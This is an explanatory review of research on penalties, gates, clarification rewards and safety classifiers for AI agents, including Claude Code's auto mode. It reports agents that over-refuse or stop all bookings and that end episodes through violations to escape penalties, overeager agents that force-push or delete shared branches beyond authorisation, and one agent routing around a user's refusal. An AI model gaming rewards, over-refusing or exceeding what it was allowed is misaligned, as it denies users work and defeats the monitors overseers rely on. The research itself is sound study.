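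Microsoft's *ADR-0024*, a design record for an agent-training toolkit, subtracts penalties based on the severity of each violation, with no matching credits, and ends the episode after a critical violation. Ending the episode prevents further damage during training, but an agent that expects more penalties may commit a critical violation to end the episode early, as with overrides in SAILR.

### Fewer destructive commands in a terminal

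Li and Shi's most realistic test used TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real shell commands inside a container, an isolated environment on a computer. The rule engine penalised destructive actions such as `rm -rf` or deleting a database. The agent was a model with 4 billion parameters, and the figures are averages of five runs:

| | Outcome reward only | With penalties for harm |
|---|---|---|
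| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The agent went from almost one violation per productive action to about one per 20, so it didn't become safer by doing less. But it still averaged 0.66 violations per episode, whereas the record on the simulated tasks was nearly clean.

Task success was near its minimum with both kinds of training, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment therefore can't show whether the penalties would make a capable agent less successful. An agent that completes most of its tasks could fail more of them by avoiding `rm -rf`, because some will require deleting a folder.

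### Four rules for designing a penalty

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Penalties should target specific actions, never a lack of progress.** An agent penalised for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by taking no steps. This rule rests mainly on that argument. The closest experiment added a small penalty for every step, which made learning worse on a four-stage file task.

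**The reward for finishing the task is worth keeping.** The Lean experiment supports this, and tests on simulated airline customer service show that the penalties must also suit the task. General rules such as "confirm before calling" made the agent stop placing risky calls within a few training steps. Rules based on the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem. They still didn't beat the outcome reward alone, because they didn't specify which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

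**Each penalty is best paired with a credit for the correct action.** In a comparison with five runs per setting, penalties without credits or demonstrations gave unreliable results, while the full method consistently produced agents that were both successful and compliant. That comparison removed credits and demonstrations together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of credits. On the file tasks, removing only the credits left more training steps with nothing to learn from and lowered final success. However, agents trained with credits drifted towards long, overly compliant episodes unless the researchers phased out the extra rewards. This is a milder form of the problem with a repeatable veto bonus.

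**The agent needs to be able to find the correct action, and a program should check it.** In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. The agent never read the access file on its own, so it never received the credit for doing so, and every method that used only rewards failed. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new example.

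#### Why a learned judge was a poor source of penalties

Li and Shi tested whether the rule engine was necessary by replacing it with the model's own judgment of its actions. The judge caught every violation, and only about 6% of the actions it flagged were permitted. Even so, the agent finished training with 0.94 violations per episode and no completed tasks, compared with 0.38 violations and 33% success under the rule engine. The agent did equally badly with a frozen copy of the judge, so changes in the judge during training weren't the cause. Li and Shi attribute the poor results to the permitted actions that the judge flagged.

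The rule engine is described as decisive in every run, but its success rate was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, consistent with one complete success and two complete failures. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using a guard model's verdicts as penalties, because even *StepGuard*'s re-weighted guard raised many false alarms.

### Training on a gate's decisions instead of a score

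Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, starts with a gate, a fixed program compiled from a written policy that refuses forbidden tool calls. The gate checks recorded runs of the agent, and each run gets the score

r = u − λv

where u is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, v is the number of calls the gate would deny, and λ is the penalty for each. If λ is 2, a successful run with one denied call scores −1, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. Training an agent to maximise this score could therefore lead straight into the inaction trap.

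Yu first trains the agent to imitate runs that succeeded without a denied call, rather than to maximise the penalised reward. The agent then learns from pairs of runs on the same task, where the preferred run is one of these clean successes and the rejected run contains a denied call. Yu cuts the rejected run off just after that call so that training can focus on it. The value of λ no longer matters, because the method only checks whether a run contained a violation. An idle run can become an example to imitate only if the task succeeds without any action.

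Yu tested this on AgentDojo's attacks with the gate off, so the results show what the agent had learned:

| Training | Runs with a forbidden call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Imitating clean successes | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Also rejecting runs with a forbidden call | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Also rejecting failed runs without a forbidden call | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |

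The last two rows use the same training method and the same preferred runs, so most of the improvement came from showing the agent which calls were forbidden. When the gate was switched back on, it intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2%.

#### Avoiding the tool instead of the forbidden use

Part of this improvement came from the agent avoiding actions, including some that its tasks required. On travel tasks, completion fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, and the agent stopped creating calendar events, which were necessary for both of the test tasks that required a change. In banking, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. The loss of useful payments was smaller than this fall suggests, because the gate had also permitted some payments that attackers requested, and the agent completed as many banking tasks as before.

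A more direct test put the agent in 41 situations where it could call a tool in either a permitted or a forbidden way. Forbidden calls fell from 56.1% to zero, and permitted calls rose slightly, from 19.5% to 24.4%. The agent had learned to distinguish permitted from forbidden payments and emails, but it made no hotel bookings or calendar events, even when they were permitted.

Some of the gate's rules were also wrong. One allowed a calendar event only if the user's message contained a word from a fixed list, so the gate refused a user who asked to "add an event" because "add" wasn't on the list. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's runs through the gate before training, to check that it doesn't refuse anything the user requested.

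In a separate airline test, preference training produced an agent that made no changes to any booking in 60 simulated conversations. It committed no violations, but its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.7%. A designer who measured only violations would have missed this drop.

### Rewarding the agent for asking first

An agent that is unsure about a command can also ask the user. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, include this option in a reward based on three kinds of request. Provided the answer has the right format, the agent earns 1 in these cases and otherwise 0:

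- The request is benign, and the agent calls the tool without asking.
- The request is malicious, and the agent refuses without calling a tool.
- The request is sensitive, and the agent asks for confirmation and then follows the answer.

The second case originally required only that the agent make no tool call. Models kept trying to use tools without the usual call marker, so the researchers added a classifier that checks for a clear refusal.

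Under this rule, an agent that always refuses earns nothing on benign requests, which removes the main incentive for inaction. But the reward for asking depends on the request's label, not on whether the agent is unsure. An agent that can't tell whether a request is benign or malicious might find out by asking, but it loses the reward if the request turns out to be benign. The simulated user also answered "yes" or "no" at random, so the agent could learn to obey the answer but not which questions bring useful information.

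After training on threats from both users and tools, the smaller of two models refused 99.9% of malicious requests on the researchers' own test, up from 0.9%. Results on ordinary tool use were less favourable. BFCL is a public test of whether a model calls tools correctly, and BFCL-Live is a companion set.

| Model | BFCL | BFCL-Live | Researchers' own test of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 95.3 | 75.2 | 56.0 |
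| After training | 91.3 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
| 14 billion parameters, before training | 95.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| After training | 67.3 | 42.2 | 94.6 |

Sha and colleagues conclude that training preserved usefulness, but only their own test supports this. All four public scores fell, three of them by more than 20 points. On the public safety tests, they also counted asking as a success, so an agent that asked about everything would have looked very safe.

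### What a question is worth

A policy can avoid both errors by asking the user, but this takes the user's time. In the even reward table, a right decision earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. If each question carries a penalty of 0.4 and the user always answers correctly, asking earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the probability of harm is p, allowing the command earns 1 − 2p and vetoing it earns 2p − 1. As in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the best choice is to allow the command when p is below 0.2, veto it when p is above 0.8, and ask in between. With no penalty for questions, the policy should ask whenever it isn't certain whether a command is harmful, and with a penalty of 1 or more, it should never ask.

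*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle without training. Its agent estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, subtracts the burden on the user, and asks only if the result is better than acting immediately. In simulated household tasks, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, about six points more than an agent that always asked. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

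The calculation includes the chance to correct a mistake afterwards. When mistakes were easy to correct, the agent often did better by acting first. Similarly, a coding agent could rename a file without asking, but it can't undo an `rm -rf` that deletes the only copy of something.

### How asking gets overused

Rewarding a model for asking questions can lead it to ask when no question is needed. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model to answer questions about financial tables, some of which were ambiguous. Asking earned +0.3 on an ambiguous question and −0.3 on a clear one. Answering directly earned −0.3 on an ambiguous question and 0 on a clear one. In the veto threshold formula, these rewards give h = 0.6 and s = 0.3, so asking has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one third.

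With the bonus, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions, up from 17.1%, and on 26.0% of clear questions, up from 3.6%. Only 16% of the questions in the dataset were ambiguous, so at these rates about 61% of the model's requests for clarification would be unnecessary. The bonus still improved the answers overall, whereas forcing an untrained model to ask every time lowered its answer score from 0.312 to 0.177.

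*When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a reward that a model could collect repeatedly by asking questions. Before the final turn, a question about at least one missing detail earns 0.8 or more, while answering earns −2, even if the model already has enough information to answer. A penalty of 2 for asking on the final turn discourages the model from asking indefinitely, but it doesn't discourage unnecessary questions on earlier turns.

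All of these experiments used simulated users, who don't get tired. Suppose a real user has started approving every request out of habit. In the earlier example, the policy earns an average reward of 0.4 if it simply allows a command with a 30% chance of harm. Asking this user leads to the same execution but subtracts 0.4 from the reward, leaving an average of 0. A policy trained with an attentive simulated user would still ask.

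*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about coding agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that fatigue, time pressure or too much information led them to give up checking what their agents did.

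These habits also affect the training data. If a designer treats every approved command as safe, a tired user's approvals will teach the veto policy to allow harmful commands. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Labelling only the refused command would miss what the practitioner was trying to prevent.

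## Claude Code's auto mode and the measured cost of wrong blocks

Approval fatigue also led Anthropic to replace the human reviewer in Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent used to ask before running most commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, launched in March 2026, a second language model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks some of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the classifier's error rates, including one measured on 10,000 real tool calls.

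### Written instructions instead of a reward

On launch day, Willison (2026) noted that the checks appeared to run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model. Anthropic confirms this and describes the model's prompt. A fixed part explains how to work out what a command will really do and what counts as the user's permission. More than twenty rules then list what to block, such as force-pushing or disabling logs, and a shorter list gives exceptions. Users can add their own rules in ordinary English.

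Auto mode shows how often a working veto policy blocks safe actions and how much those blocks matter over a long session. A policy trained by reward would have the same problem. Anthropic doesn't describe any reward for blocking or allowing an action, or any training of the classifier for this task, so auto mode can't show how a reward table shapes a veto policy.

File reads, searches and edits inside the project run automatically, without going to the classifier. Shell commands such as `rm -rf build` and `git push --force` normally go to the classifier, along with web requests and changes to files outside the project.

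The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic also tried giving it only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

### Two stages with different errors

A fast filter, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", first gives a one-word verdict. If it flags an action, the same model rereads the material, reasons about it and makes the final decision.

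| What Anthropic measured | Number of actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe calls blocked, in real use by employees | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server.

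The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can reduce wrong blocks but can't catch anything the filter missed. It released about 95% of the safe calls that the filter had flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones.

The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from about nine of 52 actions. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions where an employee refused one or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions to tune the filter and compare designs, so the miss rate on new actions could be higher.

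In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 0.4% is uncertain for a different reason. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls included file reads and other actions that skip the classifier. If half of the calls skipped it, the classifier wrongly blocked about 0.8% of the safe calls it judged.

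These figures also describe an early version. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the classifier runs by default on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. In March the rules blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, but Anthropic now allows them by default.

### How small errors add up over a session

An error rate of 0.4% per call can still affect many sessions. If every safe call has the same chance of a wrong block and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in n safe calls is

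1 − 0.996ⁿ

For an illustrative session of 200 safe calls, this is about 55%. Such a session would have 0.8 wrong blocks on average, compared with 17 if the fast filter made the final decision.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the classifier is missing information, such as the fact that a storage site belongs to their company. An agent that needs that site may be wrongly blocked several times. If wrong blocks came in runs of four, the average would still be 0.8 per session, but only about 18% of sessions would have any.

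*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, contained at least one block, right or wrong. If errors were independent and occurred on 0.4% of calls, wrong blocks alone would affect 10% of sessions after about 26 safe calls. Gusto's sessions may be short, its wrong blocks may cluster, or the classifier may have improved since March. The figure comes from Gusto's own analysis, published on Anthropic's website, and isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

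#### Counting blocked episodes

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures over-blocking as the percentage of harmless episodes in which a guard blocks at least one call. The guard Clef-Flash wrongly blocked 4.69% of permitted calls in the main test, but it blocked at least one call in 12.15% of harmless episodes. The corresponding rates for another guard, PolicyGuard-4B, were 2.43% and 2.80%. Clef-Flash's error rate was about twice as high per call but more than four times as high per episode, so the per-call rate alone isn't enough to predict how many users will encounter a wrong block.

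Longer episodes make the difference larger. On recorded sessions with about 15 calls each, the guard that Shang and colleagues trained blocked at least one call in two thirds of the harmless sessions. If errors were independent, a wrong-block rate of about 7% per call would produce this result. The test had only 18 harmless sessions, so the result is imprecise.

A count of blocked episodes treats a brief interruption the same as a block that ruins the task. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a narrower measure. They pair each dangerous task with a safe twin that has the same request and command, but the command runs harmless code. Their false-block rate is the share of safe twins in which the approver blocks the command at least once when the task needs it. This rate still doesn't show whether the agent eventually succeeds, because it may get the command through on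 a later attempt.

Accuracy on single calls also may not predict results on whole tasks. In *OSGuard*, the best guard judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly. When it supervised an agent on 45 tasks, unsafe completions fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%, or by two tasks, and the number of safe completions did not change.

### Why most blocks could be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can make more wrong blocks than correct ones if dangerous actions are rare. The table below applies auto mode's 0.4% rate of wrong blocks and 17% miss rate to 100,000 calls. The shares of overeager calls are illustrative because Anthropic hasn't published the actual share.

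| Share of calls that are overeager | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

At 1 in 1,000, about five of every six blocks stop a safe call. (It is a coincidence that the share of correct blocks is also 17%, like the miss rate.)

This doesn't necessarily mean the classifier blocks too much, because 17% is still above the 15% veto threshold from the earlier reward table, where the penalty for a missed harm is 10. But a user who finds that most blocks are mistakes may start overriding them without looking.

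If one call in 1,000 is overeager, as assumed above, adding the reasoning stage to the fast filter prevents about 8,100 wrong blocks per 100,000 calls but lets through about 10 more overeager actions. The fast filter alone would be better only if missing an overeager action were nearly 800 times as bad as a wrong block. That is possible for an action that destroys a production database, but unlikely for one that deletes a branch someone can restore.

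Giving the classifier more information can improve this trade-off by making its judgments more accurate, not just more or less cautious. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the miss rate on a series of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving the classifier more context. For example, the classifier now sees whether a project has unsaved changes before it judges a command that could discard them. Anthropic doesn't report how these improvements affected wrong blocks.

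### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands.

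| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

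The study's main gap is that it reports no rate of wrong blocks for either the testers or auto mode. A policy that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 and outscored both. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, but that figure was measured on an earlier version and a different set of commands.

The testers may also have been less careful than ordinary users, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would do them no harm. Since the study changed only the text of a request, the dangerous command probably had little to do with the task. A classifier that compares each action with the user's instructions might catch such a command more easily than an overeager action that seems to serve the task.

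The study is therefore good evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers better than an inattentive reviewer, but not that it would do better than a careful one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also cites users' approval rate for permission requests, which had reached 97% by August, as a sign of inattention. This is weaker evidence than the fall in the testers' performance over a session, which measures how they responded to commands they should have refused. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

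A comparison of real sessions also favoured auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a language model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

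### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. Anthropic says the agent therefore usually needs only one retry after a wrong block, but gives no measurements to support this.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the user takes over the approvals. If no user is present, the session ends. If errors were independent at 0.4% per call, the chance of three wrong blocks in a row would be one in 16 million. Three in a row therefore probably means that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier lacks some information, and a person can often tell which. The limit of 20 matters mainly in very long sessions, since wrong blocks alone would take an average of 5,000 safe calls to reach it.

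A similar limit on a policy trained with a veto bonus would reduce its incentive to keep blocking but not remove it, as in the earlier example with five proposals.

#### Denials with and without feedback

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how much the message sent to a blocked agent matters. Their guard uses no learned judgment and checks each tool call against formal rules, such as a requirement that the customer confirm an exchange. They tested it on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies, with five Qwen models as agents. In one version, the agent saw only that the call hadn't run. In another, it also saw which rule the call broke and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

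| | No guard | Denial only | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out correctly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

Agents often retried the same call after a bare denial. When the denial included feedback, they made fewer blocked calls and more often met the missing requirement before retrying.

The evidence that feedback helps agents finish tasks is weaker. The drop from 72.7% to 68.9% with denials without feedback is statistically significant, but the drop to 70.9% with feedback isn't. The two-point difference between the two kinds of denial isn't significant either, so it could be due to chance.

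Results also varied between models. Compared with no guard, feedback raised task completion by 4.4 points for one small model and lowered it by 6.5 points for the largest. The largest model failed 43 tasks with feedback that it had completed with bare denials, but in 35 of those failures it never received a denial, so the feedback itself can't explain much of its poor result.

Most of these blocks were correct under the guard's rules, so the experiment measures the harm from blocking in general. A wrong block may be harder to recover from, because feedback that explains the rule won't help the agent complete the task if the rule itself is mistaken.

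In a second test by Sankar and colleagues, the guard let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. Agents received feedback with each denial, but completion of harmless tasks still fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. It stayed at about 75% in the phone company tasks, which rarely required changes. An agent can't get past a missing permission by retrying, so someone has to notice the problem and change the rules.
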